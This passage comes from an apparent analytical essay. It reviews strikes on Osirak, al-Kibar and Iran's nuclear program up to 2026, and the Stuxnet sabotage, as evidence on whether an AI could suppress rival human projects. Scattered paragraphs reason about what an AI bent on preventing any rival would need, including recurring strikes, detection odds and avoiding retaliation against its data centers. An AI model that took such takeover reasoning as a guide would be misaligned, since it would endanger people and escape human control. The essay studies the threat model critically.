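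Braut-Hegghammer goes further in *Revisiting Osirak*, finding that Iraq had no covert weapons program before the raid. When Imad Khadduri, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, made a similar claim, Reiter thought it overstated. Reiter cites an order to build a weapon that Saddam supposedly gave in December 1979, but his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a defector whose reliability many people dispute. Braut-Hegghammer agrees with Tamsett that the raid pushed Iraq onto a slower and harder route, but she thinks Iraq had still reached the threshold of a weapon a decade later, despite gross inefficiency. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes a similar passage from the Duelfer Report, the American investigation of Iraq's weapons programs after the 2003 invasion. The report found that losing the reactor and failing to replace it drove Iraq to clandestine enrichment by the mid-1980s.

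By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for a secret plant with 1,000 of them. Jafar expected to have enough material for a bomb by 1993 or 1994, and the former weapons inspector David Albright estimated two bombs by 1995. Judging the effect of Israel's strike on the reactor requires estimating when Iraq would have got that far without it.

If the Israeli estimate was right and Iraq could fool the inspectors, it might have had enough plutonium by the mid-1980s, and the raid caused a delay of nearly ten years. Even with the plutonium, Iraq would not have had a bomb, because by 1991 its scientists still hadn't solved several problems of weapon design. If the French and the IAEA would have prevented diversion, as most of the technical evidence indicates, Osirak would not have led to a bomb. The timing would then have depended on when Saddam lost patience and began enriching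 uranium in secret, and the raid probably made him start sooner. The net delay was therefore most likely small, and it may well have been negative.

Iraq's failure to get a nuclear weapon by 1991 can't settle the dispute, since both sides would expect it. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed stopped the program before anyone could see when it would have succeeded.

By Braut-Hegghammer's definition of the program, Osirak was not a chokepoint, because the program did not yet exist when Israel destroyed the reactor and did not need it later. Foreigners had watched the reactor every day, but nobody was watching the program that Iraq replaced it with. A similar result would be bad for an AI trying to prevent a rival, and people who had lost a data center to a hostile AI would have at least as strong a reason as Saddam to continue somewhere else.

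### From 400 scientists to 7,000

Writers who think the raid backfired often cite the growth of Iraq's program after 1981, from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Reiter gives these figures in his article and cites two sources in a note, Hamza's appearance on CNN's Crossfire in February 2003 and the memoir Jafar published in Norwegian in 2005.

Hamza is a weak source. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who defected in 1995, called him a professional liar. Albright, who had written an article with Hamza, came to think he exaggerated his experiences in Iraq. But Hamza had prominent defenders, including former CIA director James Woolsey. Jafar is a better source because he ran the program and would have known roughly how large it was. However, he too was writing from memory years later, and he had an interest in how his work looked.

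Reiter does not say who gave each figure, which years they cover, or whether the $10 billion was an annual budget or a total. If the $10 billion was a total and the $400 million was annual, spending grew much less than it looks.

The evidence that the program grew is stronger than the evidence for how much it grew. Khadduri told the Boston Globe that the scientists had "unlimited resources" after the attack, and by 1990 Iraq had an electromagnetic separation facility and centrifuge equipment from West Germany. The figure of 7,000 is an insider's recollection, and no published budget or staff list supports it. The raid also can't explain all of the growth, because Iraq was at war with Iran until 1988 and so had another reason to want the bomb.

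### The Begin doctrine

Two days after the raid, the Israeli government's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981) described Osirak as a disguised factory for bombs that would be used against Israel. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government also declared that it would under no circumstances let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against Israelis. This became the Begin doctrine, Israel's unofficial policy of preventing hostile states in the region from getting nuclear weapons. Israel has reportedly had them since about 1967.

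Under the doctrine, a government that considers rebuilding must expect Israel to strike again, which may deter it even if the first strike did limited damage. An AI that chose to police human projects would need a similar policy, since destroying one project would do little to prevent the next.

Amos Yadlin, who flew in the Osirak raid and later headed Israeli military intelligence, defends the doctrine in his article for INSS but lists serious objections. An attack on a reactor delays a determined government by only a few years and can lead it to speed up its efforts. The attacker must also strike before the reactor starts up, because bombing it after that would scatter radioactive material.

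Iraq's lack of retaliation in 1981 had much to do with its circumstances. Yadlin points out that Iraq had no border with Israel, had no missiles that could reach it, and was at war with Iran. Iraq did fire missiles at Israel in 1991, but he thinks it would have done so even without the Osirak raid, to break up the coalition against it. Other governments condemned the raid and imposed some brief sanctions.

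### Al-Kibar, 2007

Syria was a more dangerous country to attack. It had missiles, chemical weapons and a border with Israel, and according to Yadlin it was prepared for war.

During the 1990s Syria tried to buy research reactors from Argentina and Russia, but both deals collapsed under American pressure, and it then turned to North Korea. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) uses interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials to reconstruct how Israel found out. Late in 2006 Israel began picking up signs of nuclear activity, and a large building in the desert near the Euphrates had raised suspicions. In March 2007 Israeli agents copied about three dozen photographs from the computer of Syria's atomic energy chief while he was in Vienna. The photographs showed the inside of a reactor and North Korean workers on the site. The reactor's design resembled the one at Yongbyon,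 a type that only North Korea had built in the previous 35 years.

American intelligence agencies agreed that the building was a reactor, and the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, could think of no use for it outside a weapons program. His agency still had only "low confidence" that such a program existed, because it could not find a plant for extracting plutonium or any work on a warhead. President Bush therefore proposed an ultimatum requiring Syria to dismantle the reactor under the supervision of the Security Council's five permanent members. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, refused because he feared that Syria would stall until the reactor was running. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building just after midnight on September 6, 2007.

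Israel did not publicly admit to the raid until 2018. Psychologists who had profiled President Bashar al-Assad for the Israeli military thought he might not retaliate if he could deny that anything important had happened, and Israeli officials spoke of leaving him a "zone of denial". Syria announced that its air defenses had driven off Israeli planes and that the planes had dropped munitions on empty land. Foreign governments mostly kept quiet or approved. Yadlin attributes this to the project's secrecy, North Korea's part in it, and Israel having informed its main allies while claiming no credit in public.

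Yadlin writes that the attacks on both reactors succeeded "without casualties", which is true only of the Israeli side. The Independent reports that the raid on Osirak killed at least ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. A delegate who condemned the raid in the UN Security Council that June also spoke of the deaths of Iraqis and one French technician, but acknowledged that Israel had tried to limit casualties.

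The strike on al-Kibar killed at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen, according to Makovsky. Syria's announcement that nobody was hurt is weak evidence, since Syria also concealed the reactor. Together, the two raids killed at least 21 people and perhaps nearly 50.

### What inspectors found in Syria

Assad's government cleared the site and obstructed the IAEA for years. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor, and its board found Syria in breach of its safeguards obligations. The fuel was still missing, and according to a Carnegie Endowment (2013) analysis, nobody looking for uranium in Syria was known to have seen any.

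Inspectors got further in 2024, when Assad let an IAEA team in. Samples they took at three locations connected to the reactor contained processed uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). Rebels overthrew Assad that December, and the new government promised the IAEA unrestricted access. In July 2026 it reported a hidden store of nuclear material. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told reporters that he and his team had to knock down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach it, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026).

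The store held about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, 55 tons of it in finished fuel rods, according to Murphy's *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (2026). That is roughly one full load for a reactor like Yongbyon's. The IAEA confirmed that al-Kibar was a reactor under construction and that Syria had made the fuel domestically. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe* reports that inspectors also visited a site intended for reprocessing. This partly fills the gap that had troubled the CIA in 2007.

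Grossi described the reactor as "almost completed" and very efficient at making material for weapons (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*). He would not judge what Assad's government had intended. The IAEA's board voted unanimously on September 9, 2026, to end the investigation, although the full extent of North Korea's help remains unclear.

These findings bear on whether the strike ended the program, as Singh believes, or Syria carried on elsewhere, as Collins suspects. Syria kept its uranium and a large stock of graphite. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that several research and storage sites survived the strike but were mostly inactive. The IAEA says Syria should have declared the bombed reactor, the fuel plant and the fuel store. It does not list a second reactor. Singh's view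 now looks better supported than Collins's, at least on whether Syria still had a way to make plutonium.

### Why Syria did not rebuild

Yadlin writes that the Syrian civil war guarantees that the program will not resume for decades. The war made rebuilding impractical, because the government lost control of much of the country and the jihadist group Islamic State held the reactor site for a time.

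But the war began in 2011, three and a half years after the strike, and Syria made no known attempt to build another reactor in that time. The war would also have come too late to stop the original reactor, which American officials thought in mid-2007 could start up within months. If it had then run as well as Yongbyon's, making about a bomb's worth of plutonium a year, Syria could have had two or three bombs' worth in used fuel by the time the uprising began. It would still have needed a working plant to extract the plutonium.

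Syria's dependence on a foreign supplier was probably the main reason the damage lasted until 2011. Syria could make fuel rods, but it had relied on North Korea for the reactor, and its earlier attempts to buy one elsewhere had failed. After the strike, and especially after American officials made the North Korean connection public in April 2008, a second delivery would have been far harder to hide. It is not publicly known whether North Korea refused to help again or Syria never asked. Assad also had to consider the risk of another Israeli attack. Since he had never admitted to having a reactor, he could give it up without publicly backing down.

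Iraq had also lost its foreign supplier, but it continued its program. It had more money and scientists than Syria, and it found a route that did not require a reactor. Syria seems to have had no such alternative, which made al-Kibar a real chokepoint.

Bush's ultimatum might have achieved the same result without killing anyone, but he never sent it, so we don't know whether Assad would have complied or stalled. A threat and an agreement did later work together in Syria, though with a friendlier government. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Israel bombed the entrances to one storage site soon after Assad fell and threatened to bomb it again if the nuclear material stayed there. American officials then brokered an arrangement between Syria and the IAEA. Davenport (2026), in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, reports that the Syrian government intends to keep the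 material in its own custody, under IAEA supervision.

Al-Kibar is good evidence against premise 3, because one night's attack ended a program and killed a few dozen people at most. But it also came close to failing. Israel got its proof from one official's computer when the reactor was months from completion, and American intelligence had not identified the building as a reactor. An AI that could not tolerate even one rival would want a much wider margin for error.

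However, an attacker that destroys a site the program cannot do without can succeed without finding everything else. Tons of Syrian reactor fuel went uninspected for nearly 19 years after Israel's raid, but Syria made no bomb from it because the country had no reactor to use it in.

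## Attacks on a dispersed program: Iran in 2025 and 2026

Syria lost its only reactor and had nothing to replace it. Iran in 2025 was a much harder target. It had three working enrichment plants, two of them underground, and it made its own centrifuges. Its engineers had been running centrifuges for almost twenty years. Iran also had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Israel and the United States bombed the program in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026.

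By December 2026 the known enrichment plants were in ruins, and the IAEA saw no sign that Iran was rebuilding them. But the agency had been unable to check on the uranium enriched to 60 percent since the first bombing, and the second war was not over.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked on June 13, 2025, a day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. At Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, Israeli aircraft destroyed the above-ground plant where Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent. They also destroyed the electrical equipment that powered the much larger underground halls. Centrifuges spin so fast that a sudden loss of power can wreck them, and the IAEA soon concluded that the underground machines had probably suffered severe damage.

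Israel bombed buildings at Isfahan for converting uranium from one chemical form to another, including an unfinished unit for turning enriched uranium into metal, the form that a bomb requires. It also hit an unfinished heavy water reactor near Arak and workshops in Tehran and Karaj that made centrifuge parts, and it killed nuclear scientists.

Israel had no bomb that could reach the enrichment plant at Fordo, which Iran had built inside a mountain near Qom, but the United States did. On June 22, seven American B-2 bombers dropped 14 GBU-57 bombs, which weigh about 13,600 kilograms each and bore deep into the ground before they explode. The United States had never used the GBU-57 in combat. Twelve of the bombs fell on Fordo and two on Natanz, and an American submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly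 told senators that the tunnels at Isfahan were too deep even for the GBU-57. The attack there blocked tunnel entrances but probably left much of what was inside intact.

A ceasefire took hold on June 24. Iran's government counted more than 1,000 dead, and Iranian missiles had killed about 30 people in Israel. Measured by the destruction of its target, the campaign largely succeeded. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

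### Estimates of the delay

Officials were already giving different estimates of the delay before the bombing had stopped.

| Who made the estimate | Date in 2025 | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gideon Sa'ar, Israel's foreign minister | June 21 | At least two or three years | Israeli assessments, before the American strikes |
| U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency | Leaked June 24 | Less than six months | Damage reports from the first day or so, rated low confidence |
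| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 25 | Many years | Combined effect of American and Israeli strikes |
| John Ratcliffe, CIA director | June 25 | Years to rebuild several key facilities | New intelligence from a source he called historically reliable |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | June 28 | Some enrichment again within months | Surviving equipment and expertise |
| U.S. Department of Defense | July 2 | One to two years, probably nearer two | Internal intelligence assessments |

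The estimates differ partly because officials were answering different questions. Grossi was describing how soon Iran could restart some centrifuges, and Ratcliffe how long it would take to replace large plants, so both could be right. Most of the longer estimates also came from governments that had just carried out the attack and wanted it to look successful. The shortest came from inside one of those governments, which makes it more credible, but the analysts had only about a day's evidence and could not see inside the mountain.

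The Israeli commission said the achievement could last indefinitely if Iran did not get access to nuclear material. Iran already had the material, so the estimate depended on whether Iran could get to it.

All six estimates also leave out what Iran would have done without the attack. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Iran could have enriched enough uranium for one within about a week of deciding to, and would then have needed months or longer to turn it into a working device. The strikes may have delayed a bomb by a year or two if Iran's leaders were about to order one, but they delayed nothing if the leaders were never going to. When a state keeps the option of building a weapon without using it, outsiders can at most estimate how much longer it would now take to build one after deciding to.

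Nearly eighteen months later, there is no public evidence that Iran has enriched uranium since June 2025. The Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate could still be correct, because it was about what Iran could do if it tried. Iran may not have tried, and it had only eight months between the two wars.

### The war that began in February 2026

President Donald Trump said that the strikes of June 2025 had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program. In his State of the Union address in February 2026, he said that Iran had restarted it. One of the main reasons he gave for going to war on February 28 was to deny Iran the ability to develop nuclear weapons (PTI, *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, 2026).

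The IAEA's findings give this little support. Grossi told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no activity to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities since June 2025, which includes the eight months before the war. Iran could have been working at sites the agency did not know about, but nobody has published evidence of a restart large enough to explain the war.

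The American government also had other aims, and spoke at various times of overthrowing Iran's government, answering the killing of thousands of protesters, and taking control of Iranian oil. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. They also hit Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defenses, missile and drone launch sites, and military airfields, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The attackers returned to the nuclear sites as well, and ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) describes repeated strikes on Natanz, Fordo and Isfahan over the two years. But most of those plants were already out of action, so there was less left to destroy in the second war.

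The heaviest fighting lasted until a ceasefire on April 8. Talks in Islamabad failed a few days later, and the United States began a naval blockade of Iran. On June 17, Trump signed an agreement to end the war. It called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and waived American sanctions so that Iran could immediately sell its oil freely, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Another 60 days of negotiations were supposed to follow. On July 8, the ceasefire collapsed when Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, with Iran's uranium still unaccounted for.

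The fighting since then has been intermittent. In early November the United States carried out limited strikes on Iranian air defenses while Iran was reviewing Qatari proposals to revive the nuclear talks, according to the Associated Press's *US carries out fresh strikes on Iran* (2026). Two days later Trump told CNN that new attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in the talks, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026).

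On December 1 Trump told reporters that the United States was no longer looking for an agreement "in any way, shape, or form". Benari (2026), in *Trump: US no longer seeking an agreement with Iran*, adds that indirect contacts continue, the blockade is still in place, and Trump has suggested bombing could resume in January. A senior Iranian official has threatened to hit American data centers in the region if the bombing resumes. As of early December 2026, neither the war nor the nuclear question has been settled.

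### What the IAEA has lost sight of

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iran's enrichment plants regularly. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of uranium as highly enriched as Iran's. The inspectors left Iran in early July, after its parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on terms for resuming inspections. The UN reimposed sanctions on Iran later that month, and in November Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

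Inspectors have not returned to any of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in 2025. In the most recent quarter they visited only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent and has little relevance to building a bomb.

The figure of 440.9 kilograms is the IAEA's estimate of Iran's stockpile on June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began. Reports still use it because nobody has been able to produce a newer one. In November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly complained that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the stockpile for a year and a half. Continuity of knowledge depends on an unbroken chain of measurements, seals and camera records, and once the chain breaks, inspectors have to find and measure everything again. If some of the uranium is missing when they do, Iran can say that the bombing destroyed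 it, which may be hard to disprove.

The agency also knows very little about a fourth enrichment plant. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, under the name Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, and the IAEA arranged to inspect it the next day, but Israel attacked that day and the inspectors never went. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know the plant's "exact location" or whether it holds nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, which were among the targets in 2025. It may be an empty hall or have working centrifuges a short walk from the uranium, and the planned inspection would probably have shown which.

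Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while the United States is threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities, and that it will resume its safeguards obligations when legal and actual conditions allow. The four Western powers call this stonewalling, and Grossi has said that no technical reason prevents access. Iran's argument is self-serving but has some basis. Inspectors would establish where the uranium is, and Iran has reason to worry that this information could reach governments planning the next attack. Iran has also complained to the IAEA about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program. The offer suggests that American intelligence on the program also has gaps.

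Grossi's finding that Iran has repaired nothing has the same limits. With no inspectors at the bombed sites, the agency depends largely on satellite images, which can show cranes and new roofs at Natanz but not a small workshop in a city or activity deep in a tunnel. The finding also covers only damaged facilities, and a state that had learned from two bombing campaigns would be unlikely to rebuild in the same place. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) mentions new alarm over Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz that Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike.

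### Destroyed plants and surviving uranium

The attacks destroyed most of the centrifuges at Iran's known enrichment plants, but most of the enriched uranium probably survived. How much the attacks achieved depends on whether the centrifuges or the uranium matters more.

If the danger is an Iran with a growing arsenal, the centrifuges matter more. Without large enrichment plants, Iran cannot use natural uranium to add to its highly enriched uranium, so its potential arsenal cannot exceed what it was in June 2025. The 440.9 kilograms it had then contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs at the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms each. To make an eleventh, Iran would have to replace much of what it lost at Natanz and Fordo, which would probably take years and would be hard to hide.

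If the danger is a first bomb, the uranium matters more than the destroyed plants. Enriching natural uranium to 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the work of enriching it to weapons grade, so Iran could finish enriching its stockpile with far fewer centrifuges than it used to have. In the formula for net delay, *D* (the work that the attack destroyed) is large for an arsenal but may be quite small for a single weapon.

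The size of a ruined building is a poor guide to delay, because a program will finish by whichever route is fastest after the attack. For Iran, that route would mean retrieving some of the uranium, setting up a small hidden plant, converting the product to metal and building a device. The bombing made every step harder. It buried the uranium, wrecked the centrifuge workshops and destroyed the unit for making metal. How much harder each step became is not publicly known, which is the main reason estimates of the delay differ.

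The uranium's location is only partly known. According to ynet, the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimates that 265 to 287 kilograms are under Isfahan and perhaps as much as 80 at Fordo, with the rest at Natanz. The same article says the IAEA estimated in February that nearly all of the stock was at Isfahan. If the institute is right, an attacker that removed everything from Isfahan would still leave enough for three or four bombs at the other two sites.

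Most of the uranium is stored as uranium hexafluoride in cylinders about the size of a scuba tank. People could carry these out of a tunnel without heavy vehicles, and American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that the Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through one narrow opening. The site is under constant surveillance, and there are no reports that Iran has tried to empty it.

For now, surveillance and the threat of attack partly replace inspections. Surveillance can probably detect a large recovery effort at Isfahan, but it can't confirm that every cylinder is still there. Inspectors could confirm that within weeks if Iran let them in and cleared the rubble.

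### What the two campaigns have cost

The 2026 war has killed far more people than all earlier strikes on nuclear facilities combined, excluding the wider wars that some of those strikes were part of. Iran's health ministry counts 3,528 dead in Iran. The U.S.-based group Human Rights Activists in Iran has documented 3,684 deaths, including at least 1,701 civilians by early April, and believes it has missed many soldiers. The Norway-based human rights group Hengaw puts the toll at 7,650, most of them military.

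The deadliest attack on civilians came on the first day, when an American missile hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian officials reported at least 175 deaths, according to *The costs of the Iran war* (The New York Times, 2026). Later counts give 156, including 120 pupils. The killing has continued at a lower rate since. *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll* (AlaaElDin and Singh, 2026) cites Iranian authorities as saying that one night of American strikes in September killed 18 people, four of them at a wedding.

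The war has also killed 73 people in Israel and 23 members of the American military. Iran and its allies have killed people in the Gulf states, many of them migrant workers. Lebanon's health ministry counts 4,386 deaths in the fighting there between Israel and Hezbollah, an armed group allied with Iran. The World Health Organization counts 2,361 deaths in Yemen, where the Houthis, another Iranian ally, began an offensive in September.

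Only some of these deaths resulted from counterproliferation. Israel and Hezbollah had fought before, and Yemen's civil war is more than a decade old. A campaign aimed only at nuclear sites would have killed fewer people, as the one in June 2025 did. But Israel and the United States chose to widen the second war to Iran's leaders and armed forces, and Iran responded by spreading it across the region. Governments that bomb a large state's nuclear program cannot count on keeping the war limited to that program.

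The economic effects reached much further, because Iran restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and caused the largest disruption of oil supplies on record. Oil peaked at around $120 a barrel in March. The New York Times reports that it had fallen to about $80 by mid-June, when the agreement seemed to be holding. It passed $100 again on September 9, during what *Brent crude oil rises above $100 a barrel* (Somasekhar, 2026) calls the biggest wave of attacks on shipping since the war began.

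Shipping has partly adapted since then. Morgan Stanley estimated that Middle East crude exports had recovered to 15.3 million barrels a day by mid-November, according to Ship & Bunker's *Supply Shortage Concerns Dominate Crude Trading Following Hormuz, Saudi Strikes* (2026). Crews are still in danger. Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026) reports that five tankers struck mines in or near the strait on November 30 and December 1, and that oil stood at about $96 a barrel on December 2.

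Moody's Analytics estimated in June that the war had cost American taxpayers and consumers at least $132 billion. American drivers alone had paid about $60 billion extra for fuel, or $460 per household. Pentagon spending reached $48.3 billion by November. Its earlier figure of $29 billion had excluded repairs to more than a dozen bases that Iran had damaged. The war also cut supplies of sulfur for fertilizer, and the chief economist of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization expected it to increase hunger worldwide.

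An indifferent AI would count few of these things as losses. High oil prices would matter to it only if it depended on the human economy. But damage to its own data centers or power supply would matter a great deal, and attacking anyone who can retaliate risks such damage.

Even so, this war is far from mass killing. Hengaw's count, the highest of the three, is fewer than one in ten thousand Iranians.

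### Recurring strikes

Since bombing did not remove the uranium or the knowledge of how to enrich it, Israel and the United States have come to rely on being able to bomb again. Israeli strategists call this "mowing the grass", a phrase they first used for repeated operations against armed groups in Gaza. The attacker accepts that the threat will return and plans to strike it each time. Three days after the ceasefire of June 2025, Israel's defense minister, Israel Katz, said he had ordered the military to prepare an "enforcement plan" for keeping control of Iran's skies and preventing nuclear progress.

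If the attacker can always return, a single strike may only need to delay the program by a year, because another will follow before the year is up. Each attack can also make the next one easier. Israel and the United States reduced the risk to their own aircraft by destroying Iran's air defenses, and the American strikes of November 2026 served the same purpose.

The two main weaknesses of recurring strikes are that they have no end date and that voters and allies tire of them. In November 2026 the Republican Party lost control of Congress in a landslide that many observers attributed partly to the war and its effect on prices. Trump has kept the option of striking again, but a later president might give it up, and Iran would only need to hold out until then.

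The other weakness is that the attacker has to detect every serious attempt at rebuilding. If it catches 95 percent of attempts, its chance of catching ten in a row is only about 60 percent. Iran's program has also become harder to watch since the strikes began, so the detection rate may fall from one round to the next.

An AI policing human projects would not have the first weakness, because it would face no elections and need not tire. The second would apply to it in full. This is close to Soares's point in comparing monitoring people with killing them, and Iran is the best real example of how the problem grows. The attackers control the air completely and have some of the best surveillance in the world, but they still can't locate all of the uranium.

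### Two readings of the result

Supporters of the strikes can point out that no known Iranian plant has enriched uranium since June 2025. Sanctions and negotiations had failed for almost twenty years to stop enrichment. The 2015 nuclear deal only limited it, and Iran went far beyond those limits after Trump left the deal in 2018. Iran has not rebuilt, and in June 2026 it agreed on paper to dilute its most dangerous material. Dunya News' *Trump says he does not need deal with Iran* (2026) reports that Trump called the uranium "entombed" that month and said he needed no deal to get hold of it. On this view, the lack of inspectors is only a minor problem, because Iran cannot use uranium that it would be bombed for digging up.

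Critics point to what Iran still has. Ellie Geranmayeh, an Iran specialist at the European Council on Foreign Relations, told The New York Times that "the capability is largely still there". Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, argues that the war showed that military action alone could not permanently eliminate Iran's nuclear capabilities. The bombing delayed the program, but as a result the world lost the inspectors who could have warned of a move toward a bomb.

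The critics also think Iran now has stronger reasons to want a nuclear weapon. Al-Monitor's analysis suggests that the case for building one may be growing inside Iran as the war goes on. The United States and Israel attacked Iran twice while it had no bomb. Khamenei, whom they killed, had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, and his son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, came to power during the war. These are reasons to expect Iran's leaders to decide to build a bomb, but there is no public evidence that they have. If they have, the outside world may not find out for years, as happened with Iraq after Osirak.

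The supporters are right about industrial enrichment. The plants are gone, and eighteen months without known enrichment is better than the most pessimistic early assessment suggested. Their claim that Iran cannot use its buried uranium is weaker, because it depends on surveillance that only a few governments can evaluate. The critics are right that the attacks made the program harder to see. But their claim that Iran's intentions have hardened is still a prediction, and bombing and blockade have also made it harder for Iran to act on them.

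The evidence so far suggests that the attacks deprived Iran for some years of the ability to produce a large nuclear arsenal, but left a smaller, poorly understood risk that it could build a few bombs. A state might accept that kind of risk, though an AI that could not tolerate even one rival would not.

The case still gives premise 3 less support than it first appears to. There were ways to deal with the remaining uranium without killing Iran's population. Iran could have diluted it under the June agreement if the ceasefire had held, or ground troops could have tried to seize it. Trump claimed in June that the United States could get it "right now" and that Iran could not stop it. He may have been wrong, since troops would have had to hold ground deep inside a hostile country while they dug out the tunnels. But the United States has not tried, so the case shows the limits of bombing, but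 not what a more determined attacker could have done on the ground.

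## Covert sabotage: Stuxnet and the explosions at Natanz

Saboteurs were damaging Natanz long before anyone bombed it. From about 2007, the United States and Israel used a malicious computer program, Stuxnet, to break centrifuges there, and explosions hit the site in 2020 and 2021. None of these attacks is reported to have killed anyone.

After an air strike, a government knows it was attacked, but a saboteur tries to make the damage look like the result of an accident, a bad batch of parts or staff incompetence. If the deception works, the target has nobody to retaliate against and does not fix the real cause, so the damage can continue.

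The need for concealment also limits the damage. Up to 10 percent of Iran's early centrifuges broke each year, so extra failures could pass as ordinary ones. But engineers start looking for a cause when failures rise far above the usual rate, so a saboteur who wants to stay hidden has to keep them close to it, and the plant can then replace the broken machines as it always has.

### How Stuxnet worked

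*The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) traces the operation to a dilemma facing President George W. Bush. Israel was pressing for an attack on Natanz, but after the invasion of Iraq another use of force was politically untenable. Negotiations might fail and leave Iran time to expand. Bush told his staff he needed a third option, and U.S. Strategic Command proposed a cyber operation, which became Olympic Games. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially acknowledged it, and most of what outsiders know comes from journalists' interviews and from researchers who analyzed the malware.

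Natanz's control systems had no connection to the internet, so Stuxnet had to spread from computer to computer until somebody unknowingly carried it in. Once inside, it took over some of the computers that controlled the centrifuges and occasionally made the machines spin too fast or too slowly, which strained them until some broke. Meanwhile, the operators' screens showed recordings of normal operation. The plant's managers concluded that their own people were making mistakes, and some scientists reportedly lost their jobs.

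Well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, according to an estimate by Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, quoted in Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* (2013). An earlier version, which damaged centrifuges by a different method, was active by late 2007. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), it attacked only a third of the centrifuges in each large group and could have damaged many of them without making the operators suspicious. The later version was simpler and less stealthy, and security researchers found it comparatively soon.

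The attackers also needed excellent intelligence. Iran had never told the IAEA exactly which control equipment the plant used, so whoever designed Stuxnet apparently knew more about this equipment than the inspectors who visited regularly.

In January 2010 those inspectors noticed that centrifuges were failing at an unprecedented rate. *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an excerpt from Kim Zetter's book on the operation, describes the cause as a mystery to them and apparently to the Iranian technicians. A Belarusian security company, VirusBlokAda, came across Stuxnet that June, and researchers in several countries spent the following months working out what it was for. In November President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

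A program that has to spread to reach an isolated plant will also end up on computers belonging to people who might examine it. In the popular account, Stuxnet was discovered because a programming error let it escape from Natanz. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, lists this story among the misconceptions about the attack.

### About 1,000 centrifuges

The best-known estimate of the damage, in Albright, Brannan and Walrond's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), relies on the IAEA's quarterly reports. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, or 11 to 12 percent of the 8,692 it had installed by November 2009. At the normal failure rate, Iran would have expected to lose a little over 200 in three months.

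Most of the damage was in one of the plant's large groups of centrifuges, where Iran had to disconnect 1,804 of 2,952 machines. About a third of the group was still out of use in August 2010.

Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not prove it. A batch of badly made centrifuges might also have failed together, although that would not explain why they ran for so long first. The attack left the plant's other main group of centrifuges with no obvious damage, perhaps because it used different equipment. Iran bought parts through smugglers and often changed suppliers, and the resulting mixture of parts may have protected some machines.

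The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, puts the loss at 980 centrifuges and calls this a fifth of the total at Natanz. The difference probably comes from which centrifuges are counted. In mid-2009 about 4,900 were enriching uranium, and 980 is a fifth of that number. Thousands more were installed but not yet in use.

### Output during the attack

Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rose while Stuxnet was breaking its centrifuges. In the first two rows below, the centrifuge counts come from the IAEA reports that Albright and colleagues analyzed, and the output figures come from the Cato Institute. The last row comes from *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011).

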